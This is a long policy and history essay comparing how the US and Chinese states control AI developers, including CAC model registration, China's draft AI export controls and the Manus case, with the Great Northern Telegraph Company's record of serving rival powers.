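The NSA has very likely used the model, as three news outlets have reported from their own sources. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) supports this, reporting in June that NSA teams that attack systems to test their defences had lost access because it came through Anthropic's early-access programme. It is much less certain that anyone has used Mythos in an actual attack. A separate claim that the model had broken into the NSA's own classified systems spread widely that month, but according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk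 Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*, the journalist whose quotation started it said people had taken the quotation out of context.

None of these reports suggests that the NSA reads other customers' conversations with Claude. They bear on neutrality because lending engineers to adapt a hacking tool goes beyond the ordinary service that the carriers' rule excused, and Anthropic would not lend any to the NSA's Chinese or Russian counterparts. British intelligence officials have said that they can also use Mythos, through Britain's AI Security Institute, so an ally has access while the countries whose networks the NSA is reportedly examining do not.

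## How China directs its private AI developers

A foreign ministry that distrusts American developers can buy from Chinese ones, most of which are also private companies. DeepSeek, for example, reportedly raised $15 billion in October 2026 from the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). The Chinese government can direct such a company in many ways without owning it.

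### Registering a model

Since August 2023, developers have had to register generative AI services that could influence public opinion with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before offering them to the Chinese public. A 2024 technical standard describes how to test a model for registration. The developer writes at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions on a forbidden list. To stop developers from making the model refuse everything, the standard adds a list of sensitive questions that the model should answer, of which it may refuse no more than 5%.

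Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2023) found that controlling information was a central aim of these rules and of two earlier sets, on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media. Zhang (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of China’s Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that people have paid too much attention to the restrictions. In her view, the rules give the Chinese public little protection and mostly help the industry, by signalling official support and coordinating companies. Both can be true, because a government can be strict about politics and relaxed about most other things.

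China has no general AI law. The legislature put one on its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but nobody has published an official draft, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. Agencies issue narrower rules instead. In April 2026, ten of them set up ethics reviews for AI research, according to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*.

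The registration rule covers only services offered to the public in China, but a developer that trains one model for everybody passes the censors' preferences on to customers abroad. In 2025 the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models it tested. The centre is part of a rival government, but one would expect this result from models that had to pass the Chinese test.

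### Data, chips and customers

The CAC also reviews companies for data security risks, and it can disrupt their plans abroad. Two days after the ride-hailing company Didi listed in New York in 2021, the CAC opened a cybersecurity review and soon told app stores to remove Didi's app. Didi left the New York exchange the next year, and the CAC fined it about $1.2 billion.

Under the Data Security Law of 2021, a company needs official approval to give foreign courts or police any data stored in China. Therefore, a Chinese developer that stores its customers' conversations in China cannot answer valid legal demands from every government in the same way, as Apple tried to do.

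Officials also influence which chips developers use. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies to stop testing and ordering an Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market. The newspaper also reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei chips, and that DeepSeek returned to Nvidia chips for training after repeated failures. If that is right, the advice delayed the model, but DeepSeek could still stop following it.

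The state is building up computing power that it can distribute. The Cairo Review describes pressure on the largest state-owned companies to build more, and plans for the government to buy and lease computing power and manage its distribution nationally. American chip rules make this supply more valuable to Chinese developers by limiting what they can buy or rent elsewhere.

Government bodies and state-owned companies are also important customers, and many of them installed DeepSeek's models in early 2025. Financial regulators are drafting guidelines under which banks would file their use of outside models with the CAC, according to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*. A developer that fell out with officials could lose much of its home market without breaking any law.

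### Party branches and informal instructions

The Communist Party's charter calls for a branch in any organisation with at least three party members, and Chinese law requires companies to accommodate it. In a private company the branch usually has no formal vote on business decisions, but it gives the Party people inside who know what the company is doing. Sometimes the state also gets a vote, as in 2021, when a state-backed investor bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and got one of its three board seats.

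The Private Economy Promotion Law, in force since May 2025, is meant to reassure private companies. It promises them equal treatment with state-owned ones and forbids officials to misuse criminal or administrative powers in commercial disputes. It also requires business owners to support the Party's leadership and makes party branches responsible for guiding companies politically. A company might use the law against a local official who demanded money, but it would help little against a national security instruction from Beijing.

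Officials often give such instructions in private, before any rule exists. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* describes closed-door talks, which began in June 2026, about limiting foreigners' access to the most advanced Chinese models. The commerce ministry led the talks, and Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (also known as Z.AI) took part. The options ranged from light registration to keeping the best future models inside China.

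Chinese officials also use informal guidance to limit travel. In early 2025 American news outlets reported that officials had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, and that some DeepSeek employees had handed over their passports. If there is no published order, employees have nothing to appeal against.

### The National Intelligence Law

Western governments that distrust Chinese technology companies usually cite Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017. It requires every organisation and citizen to "support, assist and cooperate with" state intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to keep secret whatever they learn about it. Another article lets intelligence agencies ask for this help, and people who obstruct the agencies can be detained for up to fifteen days.

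Lawyers disagree about how far the duty goes. In 2018 the telecoms company Huawei gave American regulators an opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, which concluded that the government could not use the law to make a company plant back doors in its equipment. The words "in accordance with the law" support this view by suggesting that an agency needs some other legal authority for what it asks. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied that the opinion had answered the wrong question, because the government's power over Huawei did not depend on a statute and Huawei could not rely on a court to protect it if it refused.

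Jeremy Daum, who translates Chinese laws into English, thinks critics make too much of Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law because it is a general declaration and the authorities already had other powers. The Cybersecurity Law, for instance, requires network operators to give technical support to the police and state security agencies. An AI developer with an online service would probably count as a network operator.

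Clarke's and Daum's readings both make Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law less important, but neither offers foreign customers much reassurance. An American company that receives a Section 702 directive can challenge it in a secret court, while a Chinese developer has no comparable court.

### Manus tries to leave

Cable companies could sometimes move a station to escape a strict government, and the Chinese company Manus tried something similar. It became well known in the spring of 2025 for an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for its user, and moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore that summer. In December the American company Meta announced that it would buy Manus for $2 billion to $2.5 billion, according to the Chinese magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣 [Rong], 2026).

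Several Chinese ministries began investigating the purchase within two weeks. Other governments normally have little say when an American company buys a Singaporean one, but Manus had developed its technology in China and its founders were Chinese. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had barred two of the founders from leaving China. In April the Chinese office that reviews foreign investment for security risks prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it. Manus announced in August that it was an independent company again.

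Rong regards the Singapore company as a shell, and mentions that a research institute at Fudan University compared such moves to taking a bath before going abroad. But the company brought its core staff with it, which a shell doesn't normally do. Although Singapore was by then largely the company's home state, Beijing looked at where the engineers had built the product.

China had already used export rules to influence a sale of TikTok. In August 2020, three weeks after President Trump issued an order against TikTok, the commerce ministry restricted exports of technology for sending people personalised information, according to Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China*. The restriction covered TikTok's recommendation system, so ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, would need a licence to sell the system to an American buyer.

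### The draft export controls of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 the commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and the science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to the list. Of these, 23 concern AI and fall under large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing, according to MOFCOM's official notice, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026). The public had until 15 November to comment.

The draft would ban some exports outright, including models trained on "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese data law, and high-performance agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a transcript of the ministry's answers to reporters, also lists technology that uses AI to write and mutate malicious software.

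Other technologies would need a licence. A large model falls into this group if its developer trained it on "important data", a less sensitive category, or if it meets any one of three tests that Rong lists: at least 10^26 calculations in training, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place among the ten best models in the world. President Biden used the first figure in 2023 as the threshold above which American developers had to report their models. Under the last test, a competitor's release could bring a Chinese developer under the controls or remove it from them.

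The rules depend on how a foreign customer gets the model:

| How a restricted model reaches a foreign customer | What the draft would require |
|---|---|
| Online, through a website, an app or a programming interface | Nothing |
| As a light version on the customer's own device | Nothing |
| As weights that the developer has already published | Nothing |
| As a new open-source release | An automatic licence |
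| From the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | An automatic licence may be available |
| As a full installation on other servers abroad | An export licence |

Rong applies this to actual models. Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters, but ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so the exemption for published work does not cover it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten. The draft would hardly affect that model, because DeepSeek has already published its weights.

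As written, the draft is less restrictive than the American order on Fable 5, which treated a foreigner's use of a hosted model as an export. But it leaves Beijing with the most control over the arrangement that would best protect a foreign ministry. A ministry can send its questions to a server in China without permission. The developer needs a licence to put a powerful closed model on the ministry's own machines, where the developer can't read those questions.

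The ministry promises automatic licences that will let developers export almost as soon as they apply, but officials could slow approvals later without writing a new law. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites a July Reuters report that officials had discussed restricting overseas access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones. The October draft does not include such restrictions, which suggests that companies had some success in the talks.

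The ministry says the controls target no particular country. It also promises easier exports for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China proposed. The government could therefore treat a developer's customers differently depending on which organisations their governments have joined.

### Registering before the rules exist

One part of the proposal, a registration requirement, took effect immediately. Until the final list is in force, companies must register before they export any of the proposed technologies, and must also register exports already under way. The requirement covers selling the technology to a foreign owner, licensing it for use abroad, and a foreigner taking control of the company that owns it, as Meta would have done with Manus. The company must report who will receive the technology, in which country, for what purpose and at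 what price. China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) cites a trade lawyer, Ting Peng, who points out that the requirement can affect investments and corporate deals as well as ordinary technology transfers.

On 22 October a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and obtained the right to release models openly and license them abroad. Neither company immediately replied to questions from Reuters. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) notes that foreigners were already using DeepSeek. The notice only requires companies to supply information, but the account described registration as granting permission. If officials see it the same way, registration already works much like a licence.

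### Why Beijing steers

The Cairo Review argues that China has less reason than the United States to seize an AI developer because it has so many other means of control. The Review calls this "state steering". Officials can get a company to serve national goals by deciding what computing power it receives, which state-owned partners it works with and which standards it must meet, while the company keeps its owners and its profits.

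Heavier control would also risk driving away researchers, as an American takeover would. The article adds that Chinese developers rely on competition with one another and contact with researchers abroad. It cites policy documents that stress better pay, easier movement between companies and research institutes, and support for private firms as signs that Beijing knows this.

Manus is some evidence for the worry that state control drives talent abroad, because its founders moved when they could. The next founders may decide to start in Singapore. But the threat of losing researchers is weaker than it looks, because a government can keep people in the country by holding their passports, though it can't make them work well.

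The Cairo Review expects Beijing to go further if a developer became indispensable and resisted guidance, if a model caused a serious incident, or in a crisis over Taiwan. Beijing would also worry if developers came to depend on computing abroad in ways officials could not control. Moonshot's abandoned deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia might have come close to creating such dependence, so the American rule that ended the deal may have spared Moonshot a dispute with Beijing. Even in these cases, the article expects Beijing to tighten licensing and require government access before resorting to any change of ownership.

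### The case that they are already state instruments

Many American analysts think this distinction between steering and owning makes little difference because, the Cairo Review reports, they see Chinese developers as already nationalised in all but name. The US government has acted on a similar view. In January 2025 it restricted exports to Zhipu, saying the company's research helped modernise the Chinese military. Chinese local government funds invested in Zhipu soon afterwards. In June 2025 an unnamed senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek was willingly helping China's military and intelligence services, and that it appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the army and the defence industry.

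The procurement records are weak evidence of what DeepSeek itself did, because anyone can download its models. Chinese military researchers have also adapted Meta's Llama, which anyone can download too, and that does not show that Meta works for the Chinese army. The official also said that DeepSeek had provided services directly to military research institutes. That would be much more serious, but the public has not seen the evidence. The Cairo Review says there is no evidence that Chinese developers are deeply involved in the military industry, and contrasts them with Anthropic, whose engineers reportedly work inside the NSA.

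Beijing also defends its developers. In October 2026 its commerce ministry said it firmly opposed American sanctions on Chinese AI companies (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, 2026). Governments everywhere defend private companies this way, so the statement is weak evidence of who runs them.

Manus is the best evidence against the strongest version of the American view, that Chinese AI developers are instruments of the state. A state instrument would not have moved to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta, and the government would not have needed months and a formal prohibition to stop the sale. But Manus could do little once Beijing objected. No Chinese developer is known to have publicly refused its government or taken it to court, as Anthropic did in the United States, so foreign customers have no example of one that resisted state pressure.

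## Companies that tried to serve every power: the Great Northern Telegraph Company

The Great Northern Telegraph Company is the best evidence from the cable era that a private company could serve every power. For about seventy years it carried telegrams for Britain, Russia, China and Japan, which were often rivals and sometimes at war with one another. Britain and the United States could claim their cable companies in a crisis, whereas Great Northern was based in Denmark, which had a small navy and no colonies in Asia.

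### A Danish company with British money

Denmark's war with Prussia and Austria in 1864 cut the country's telegraph lines to the south and west, and messages to its northern neighbours had to go round the top of the Baltic. *The Far Eastern Telegraphs* (Ahvenainen, 1981) describes how Carl Frederik Tietgen, director of a Copenhagen bank, set out to give the northern countries their own lines. His partners included a British cable manufacturer and a Danish merchant who lived in Newcastle.

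On 1 June 1869 Tietgen and his partners merged three small companies into the Great Northern, with a capital of £400,000. They hoped a larger company would attract London investors, who tended to ignore small ones. The Great Northern's cables linked Britain to Russia through Scandinavia, without touching Germany.

### The Russian concession

Russia was then building a telegraph line across Siberia and wanted someone to lay cables from its Pacific coast to Japan and China. Tietgen had two rivals for the contract. John Dunn, a Shanghai merchant, was working with the London bankers Chadwicks, Adamson, Collier & Co. Serge Abaza, a Russian, had the backing of John Pender, who built up the Eastern group.

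Tietgen told the Russian government that Britain would use a British cable to help its own trade and policy. He said his company would be Danish in name but would look after Russian interests, and could employ Russian staff. He also offered to build a cable factory on the Pacific coast to break the British hold on the industry.

He won the contract on 23 October 1869. It gave his group a thirty-year exclusive right to connect sea cables to Russia's lines on the Asian coast, and 60% of the revenue from traffic between Europe and Asia. Russia kept the other 40%. The group had two years to open a service to Japan and Shanghai, and deposited 150,000 roubles as a guarantee. Russian officials would supervise the company's staff at the border stations and had the right to control telegrams, so a British merchant who used the northern route had to trust Russia as well as Denmark.

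CPH Post's *The Great Dane who was the forefather of modern communication* gives much of the credit to the marriage, a few years earlier, of the Danish king's daughter Dagmar to the heir to the Russian throne. Ahvenainen also thinks the ties between the two courts were crucial, and adds that Russian officials liked receiving Danish honours. But the Russians had been willing to deal with the British too. In March 1869 they had agreed with Dunn's group on nearly everything except the price of telegrams. The marriage probably helped Tietgen mainly because the bids were close. He also benefited because Denmark, unlike Britain, was not Russia's rival in Asia.

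After Tietgen won, Dunn's bankers underwrote the capital of the new company he set up in January 1870 for the Asian cables. Tietgen had promised to free Russia from British cables, but the company raised its £600,000 mostly from British investors, and three-quarters of its shares were registered in London. The Foreign Office eventually saw his letter to the Russians and treated its hostile passages as a way to win them over.

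### Landing in Japan, Hong Kong and Shanghai

The company still needed permission to bring its cables ashore. Denmark had no regular diplomats in China or Japan, so it asked Russia, Britain, France and the Netherlands for help. All four agreed, Britain on the condition that the company not seek a monopoly.

On 20 September 1870, Japan gave the company permission to land cables at Nagasaki and Yokohama, but its foreign staff would be subject to Japanese law. In Hong Kong, the British government at first refused permission because it believed the company had exclusive rights in China. It relented when the company explained that it had none.

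When the Danish envoy, Julius Sick, asked that autumn for a place to land a cable, China refused outright. Its officials had just let a British company end a cable on a hulk, an old ship moored off Shanghai, but would not let the company bring it ashore. They told the British minister that "water must be water, land must be land".

The company landed the cable anyway, bringing its end ashore in Shanghai's foreign settlement under cover of darkness on 8 December 1870. The Danish navy had lent it a frigate, the *Tordenskjold*, and a young naval officer, Edouard Suenson, directed the work. The company later justified the landing with a letter from Anson Burlingame, an American whom China had sent to Europe as its envoy. Burlingame had told Tietgen that the connection could be "securely made". The company probably did not think the letter was enough, since Sick had asked in Peking.

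Accounts differ on what the Danish frigate did. *The Great Northern Telegraph Company*, published by History of the Atlantic Cable & Undersea Communications, says that three cable ships did most of the laying and the frigate laid some of the shore ends. CPH Post says the frigate was there to keep off pirates. It was useful for both tasks, but it did not win the company any of its permissions. Russia, Japan and Hong Kong granted theirs for other reasons, and a single frigate could not have forced China to grant one.

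The service to Europe through Siberia opened on 1 January 1872. GN's *Born Global*, a history by the company's modern successor, says the line cut the time for a message from weeks to minutes. Ahvenainen's evidence from newspapers in China shows a smaller improvement, with news that used to take 25 to 30 days now arriving in a couple of days.

The landing at Shanghai fails the test of equal treatment. The company was even-handed among the powers that could hurt it, which did not yet include China. It accepted the conditions that Japan and Britain set, but went ahead with the Shanghai landing after China refused. It could do this because the stronger powers wanted the cable. In December 1874 the ministers of Britain, Russia, the United States, Germany, France and Denmark each sent China an identical note asking it to protect the company's cables from thieves and vandals. China replied that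 it had told its provincial governors to consider what they could do.

### Dividing the East with the British company

The Great Northern's main competitor was Pender's China Submarine Telegraph Company, which was laying a cable from Singapore to Hong Kong. Neither company was sure there would be enough traffic for two lines along the Chinese coast. In May 1870 they divided the region, and in 1873 the British company became part of Eastern Extension. Their agreements grew closer over the next thirteen years:

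| Date | Territory | Income |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May 1870 | The Great Northern stays out of everywhere south of Hong Kong. The British company stays out of Japan and everywhere north of Shanghai. | The Great Northern lays and runs the Shanghai–Hong Kong cable. The companies share the receipts equally, after a fixed charge for its costs. |
| 11 February 1873 | No change | The companies put an agreed part of their income from traffic between China and Europe or beyond into a joint purse, and split it equally. |
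| 1875 | No change | The purse continues, with a new price of 10 francs a word. |
| 12 January 1883 | Northern China goes to the Great Northern and southern China to Eastern Extension. | Each company has a Shanghai–Hong Kong cable. The Great Northern takes the first £15,000 and Eastern Extension £14,000, and they split the rest. Japan's traffic with Europe joins the pooled income. |

Because of the joint purse, neither company lost much when a customer chose the other's route. The arrangement let them raise the price of a twenty-word telegram between China and Europe from 100 francs to 150 in 1873. Russia received 50 francs of that for each telegram sent by the Siberian route.

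The arrangement nearly collapsed in 1881. The Great Northern had helped China build its first long telegraph line, from Shanghai to Tientsin, and was on good terms with Li Hung-chang, the viceroy in charge of the line. On 8 June Li approved a concession that barred every other company from landing cables in China for twenty years. China also promised not to build lines that competed with the company's cables. Foreign telegrams would go north through Russia unless the sender chose otherwise, and Chinese ministers abroad could use the company's cables for free.

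The concession was what Britain had told the company not to seek, and it would have sent most of China's new foreign traffic through Russia. The 1870 agreement also forbade either company to make separate arrangements between Hong Kong and Shanghai. The American minister in Peking, James Angell, told Chinese officials that a monopoly would keep out a future American cable. In November 1882 the British, American, French and German ministers sent identical notes against the concession. All four had signed notes on the company's behalf eight years earlier, and this time only the Russian minister did not join the protest.

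Li began to regret the deal, and the Chinese government did not ratify it. Eastern Extension meanwhile prepared to lay its own cable from Hong Kong to Shanghai. The Great Northern wanted to lay one too, but Eastern Extension already had a finished cable, made for the route between Suez and Aden. Eastern Extension's ship left London on the last day of 1882. The Foreign Office hinted that Hong Kong would not admit a new Danish cable unless the companies reached an agreement.

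The two companies came to terms twelve days later. Under the 1883 agreement, which was to last until 1912, Eastern Extension got an equal share in whatever the Great Northern had won from China and a more limited share in its rights in Japan. Neither company could seek new privileges from Britain, China or Japan without the other, so the Great Northern gave up the freedom to make its own deals with three of the four governments it served.

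Great Northern got British protection in return. In April 1883 China ordered the removal of an overhead line between Shanghai and the coast at Woosung, which the company had built without permission. The Foreign Office cabled its officials: "Do what you can to prevent the removal of the Northern line". It also defended the company's station at Amoy, which had no licence either.

The company was also careful to keep Russia happy. In July 1882 Russia had turned a promised loan into a grant, payable over thirty years, and extended the company's concessions to 1912. The company in turn agreed to lay a second set of cables in the East. When it signed with Eastern Extension six months later, it assured St Petersburg that it would protect Russia's income from the traffic as far as it could. Russian diplomats looked after Denmark's interests in China until 1912.

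Great Northern dealt with the powers skilfully but did not treat them equally. Russia received promises of loyalty and a share of the revenue. British investors received half the profits of the joint business. China received technical help and free telegrams for its ministers, but had to tolerate stations it had not authorized.

### British suspicion in Hong Kong

British officials never fully trusted the company. Under the 1870 agreement, the Great Northern and the British company each had offices in Shanghai and Hong Kong, but the Great Northern's staff sent all the messages between the two cities, including those that customers had given to the British company. This meant that a Danish company handled the first leg of a British merchant's telegram from Shanghai to London.

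When the companies discussed a second cable in the summer of 1882, they argued about who would operate it. The Great Northern insisted on Danish operators, while Eastern Extension insisted on appointing the operators itself. The Great Northern then proposed that each company run one end, with the British in Hong Kong and the Danes in Shanghai, but Eastern Extension turned that down too.

Hong Kong's government had also given the Great Northern the right to run a telephone cable across the harbour to Kowloon. A Chinese company was about to build a telegraph line from Canton to Kowloon with the Great Northern's equipment, and British officials feared that the Danes could carry the line's messages across the harbour by telephone. The Colonial Office had the licence cancelled before anyone laid the cable.

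Dunn, who by then worked for the rival Eastern Extension, called the Great Northern a "hired tool" for Russian purposes. He complained that Britain was losing ground in China to Danes whose commercial interests were "ham, butter and cherry brandy". He had lost the Russian contract to those same Danes, so his opinion is weak evidence on its own. But the Foreign Office also thought it intolerable for a foreign company so close to Russia to control every telegraph connection in China. Pender, however, told the Foreign Office in 1882 that a company from a small country was more likely than an English one to win favours in China, and that Eastern Extension could share in them.

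### Demands from Russia and Japan

Great Northern's dependence on Russia could put its other supporters in an awkward position. In 1887 the company joined Eastern Extension and the Chinese telegraph administration in a plan to fix the price of international telegrams from China. The British and Russian ministers in Peking both supported the plan, the Russian on Denmark's behalf. Then the Russian government objected because it wanted China to build an overland line to the Siberian border at Kiachta first, so the minister representing Denmark now had instructions from a government that opposed the Danish company's plan.

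The Great Northern survived the Russian revolution of 1917 and, according to CPH Post, was the first foreign business to deal with the Bolsheviks. Few foreign companies lasted as long there. CPH Post calls it the only one that Stalin allowed to stay in the 1930s, but Japanese companies kept oil and coal concessions on Sakhalin into the 1940s. Copenhagen Business School's *New book by Kurt Jacobsen*, which introduces a 2019 history of the Great Northern, lists Stalin's purges among the upheavals during which the company kept its lines running.

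Japan demanded more from the company in 1882 than it had in 1870. It granted a twenty-year monopoly on cables to the Asian mainland, which could run for up to thirty years if Russia and China granted similar terms. In exchange, the company had to lay a cable to Korea, duplicate its existing cables and carry government telegrams at half price. The Japanese government owned the stations.

The Great Northern could still serve Japan after its monopoly ended in 1912, but Japan now had the money and engineers to do without it. In 1915 Japan opened its own cable between Nagasaki and Shanghai.

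### Denmark's censors

Denmark stayed out of the First World War, and its position made it a junction for telegrams across northern Europe. From 1 August 1914 its telegraph authorities sent their stations a stream of censorship instructions. Staff had to stop coded messages, telegrams in unapproved languages, and anything that might compromise Danish neutrality.

These rules had the same wording for everyone, as the Hague Convention required, but customers in Copenhagen still lost the right to send private messages. British censors also checked telegrams sent to London. The censors blacklisted even a serving Danish minister, Thorvald Stauning, mainly because of his links with German Social Democrats.

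People soon got around the rules by telephoning Sweden or Norway, and in 1916 the Danish authorities began to tighten control of the telephones too. Danish, Swedish and Norwegian officials met in April 1917 and agreed that the biggest gap was in Norway, where private individuals could still send coded telegrams abroad.

Denmark censored the Great Northern's traffic because a message from either belligerent could get the country into trouble, even though nobody had accused the company of taking sides. A neutral home state will protect its own neutrality before it protects a company's customers, and Denmark had more reason than most to worry because it could not have defended itself against Britain or Germany.

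### China takes back its cable rights

China started to recover control in 1883, when the Great Northern sold the Woosung line to the Chinese telegraph administration and rented part of its station. This finally made the company's presence there legal. Eastern Extension also had to hand its land connection to the administration, and China gained a say over traffic on its own soil.

The sea cables were harder to recover. After the Boxer rising of 1900, the two companies obtained an extension of their exclusive rights to the end of 1930. By then the Nationalist government was trying to end the privileges that foreigners had taken from the old empire, and it refused to renew the monopoly. The companies kept their cables in place under new contracts. Radio had also given China a way to reach other countries without either company.

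The Great Northern had helped China gain this independence. It had trained Chinese telegraph operators at Li's school in Tientsin, and its staff had devised a code that gave each Chinese character a four-digit number, so clerks could send Chinese by Morse. The company gained money and influence from this work, but it was also teaching the Chinese to run telegraphs without Danish help.

### The German occupation

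German troops occupied Denmark on 9 April 1940. This put the Great Northern's directors under the control of one side in the war, while the company's North Sea cables ended in Britain, which was on the other. Treating all governments alike could not help a company in that position. Denmark, its home state, had not joined the war or changed its law, but it could no longer protect the company from Germany or represent it in London.

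The company stayed in business. In August 1940, while Germany and the Soviet Union were still at peace, it sold one of its repair ships to the Soviets. After the war, according to History of the Atlantic Cable & Undersea Communications, it abandoned all its old Far Eastern cables except the two between Vladivostok and Nagasaki. It lost a ship to a mine in the Gulf of Finland in 1947 while restoring its European lines. The directors also used the company's reserves to buy other businesses, which eventually earned most of its profits.

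### What historians make of the cables

Historians disagree about whether states or investors controlled the cable industry. Daniel Headrick argues in *The Invisible Weapon* (1991) that cables were an instrument of state power, which governments valued for secrecy and control. *Submarine Telegraph Cables* (2001), which Headrick wrote with Pascal Griset, describes international telecommunication as both a business and "a political enterprise", and links Britain's near monopoly to its industry, capital and merchant fleet.

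Dwayne Winseck and Robert Pike put more weight on money in *Communication and Empire* (2007). They point out that investors from several countries owned the cable companies, which formed cartels that often cut across national rivalries. In *Wiring the World* (2016), Simone Müller finds a cosmopolitan class of engineers and financiers who knew one another and thought of the whole world as their market.

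The Great Northern's finances fit Winseck and Pike's argument very well. British investors put up most of the money for a company that had promised to resist British influence, and the joint purse gave it and its main competitor the same interest in high prices. The two companies fought for about eighteen months and then signed an agreement for almost thirty years, which their nationalities alone would not have predicted.

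Müller's account explains how the company came about, since Tietgen's circle crossed borders easily and Suenson had served in the French navy. It explains less about how the company behaved afterwards. Even if these men were cosmopolitan, they also appealed to nationality when competing for contracts. Tietgen used his nationality to promote himself to the Russians, and Dunn used it against him.

Headrick gives the best account of when the arrangements started and stopped. Although the company's owners could decide how to share the income, they depended on governments to earn any. The cartel could divide China's traffic, but it needed Russia to grant the first concession, Britain to admit the cable to Hong Kong, and the great powers to hold off Chinese officials. Four ministers helped block the 1881 monopoly, which Russia alone supported, and Japan and China ended the privileges when they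 were strong enough.

### What the company's neutrality rested on

The Great Northern's position depended on five conditions, which did not all fail at once:

- Britain and Russia each had a reason to want the company. Russia wanted a route that Britain did not control, while British merchants gained a second route to China and British investors gained an income.
- Denmark was too weak to threaten anyone, so neither empire was helping a rival by granting the company a licence.
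- The company shared its income with its strongest competitor. After 1883 Britain would have hurt Eastern Extension by driving the Danes out.
- China and Japan could not yet run their own international cables. This ended in Japan soon after 1912 and in China around 1930.
- Denmark stayed independent and at peace with the company's customers, until April 1940.

Denmark's legal neutrality mattered less than it seems. The country took a side in the Cold War when it joined NATO in 1949, but twenty years later the Great Northern and a Japanese company laid a new cable between Japan, an American ally, and the Soviet port of Nakhodka. The Japanese and Soviet governments both wanted the connection, and it stayed in service until 1996.

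## Where AI developers stand and what could make them less dependent on one state

The Great Northern's directors courted every power because their business needed all of them. The leading American AI developers, by contrast, say openly that they want the United States and its allies to stay ahead of China. Anthropic has turned away paying customers for that reason, though no American law required it.

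### Anthropic's case for a democratic lead

Anthropic's terms already barred users in China and several other countries. In September 2025 the company extended the ban to businesses majority-owned by companies headquartered there. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) explains that the ban covers overseas operations because Anthropic feared that subsidiaries abroad could use its technology to help a hostile military. A software firm in Singapore would therefore lose access if its majority owner were headquartered in Shanghai, but not if the owner were headquartered in Paris.

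Anthropic's ban on China-controlled firms cost it revenue. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) put the amount at stake in the hundreds of millions, and called the ban the first public move by a major American AI company to shut out customers because of who owned them. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee that AI companies "have a responsibility to put America's national security first". A company that believes this cannot pass the equal-treatment test, and Anthropic has never claimed to. Its loyalty did little to protect it at home, where Hegseth announced less than three months after that testimony that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk.

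Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, bases the policy on a forecast that AI systems amounting to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" will arrive, perhaps within a year or two, and become the main source of military and economic power. He thinks a country three years behind might be like medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. In June 2026, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely among its members and deny them to adversaries. Members would defend one another with AI and renounce its use for repression. Other countries could join by meeting the coalition's standards, and ideally all of them would, but the coalition would deliberately make staying outside less attractive.

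In a September essay, Amodei urged the US government to keep advanced AI chips and the machines that make them out of Chinese hands, and to crack down on Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad. China's commerce ministry dismissed the essay as a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The US rule on remote access to chips followed two months later.

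Another co-founder, Jack Clark, made a different argument against neutrality to a House committee. AI systems reflect the societies that build them, he said, so AI from an authoritarian country will carry authoritarianism whatever its developers want (Clark, 2025). China's registration tests, which reward models for avoiding forbidden subjects, give this claim some support. But if Clark is right, American models are not neutral either, and a ministry in Jakarta could reasonably distrust both American and Chinese models.

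### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has sought partnerships with foreign governments more actively, though as an American company working with the US government. Its OpenAI for Countries programme, launched in 2025, helps governments build data centres on their own territory. OpenAI offered it to countries that would rather build on "democratic AI rails", and said that partnering closely with the US government was the best way to advance democratic AI. In a separate paper on security, OpenAI listed three principles for the programme, one of which was to keep the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in America, so partner countries would get less advanced data centres.

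OpenAI's partners in cyber defence are all American allies. *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) lists Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, France, Germany, Poland, the Netherlands and several EU institutions, along with a separate partnership with Britain. According to the same statement, OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions.

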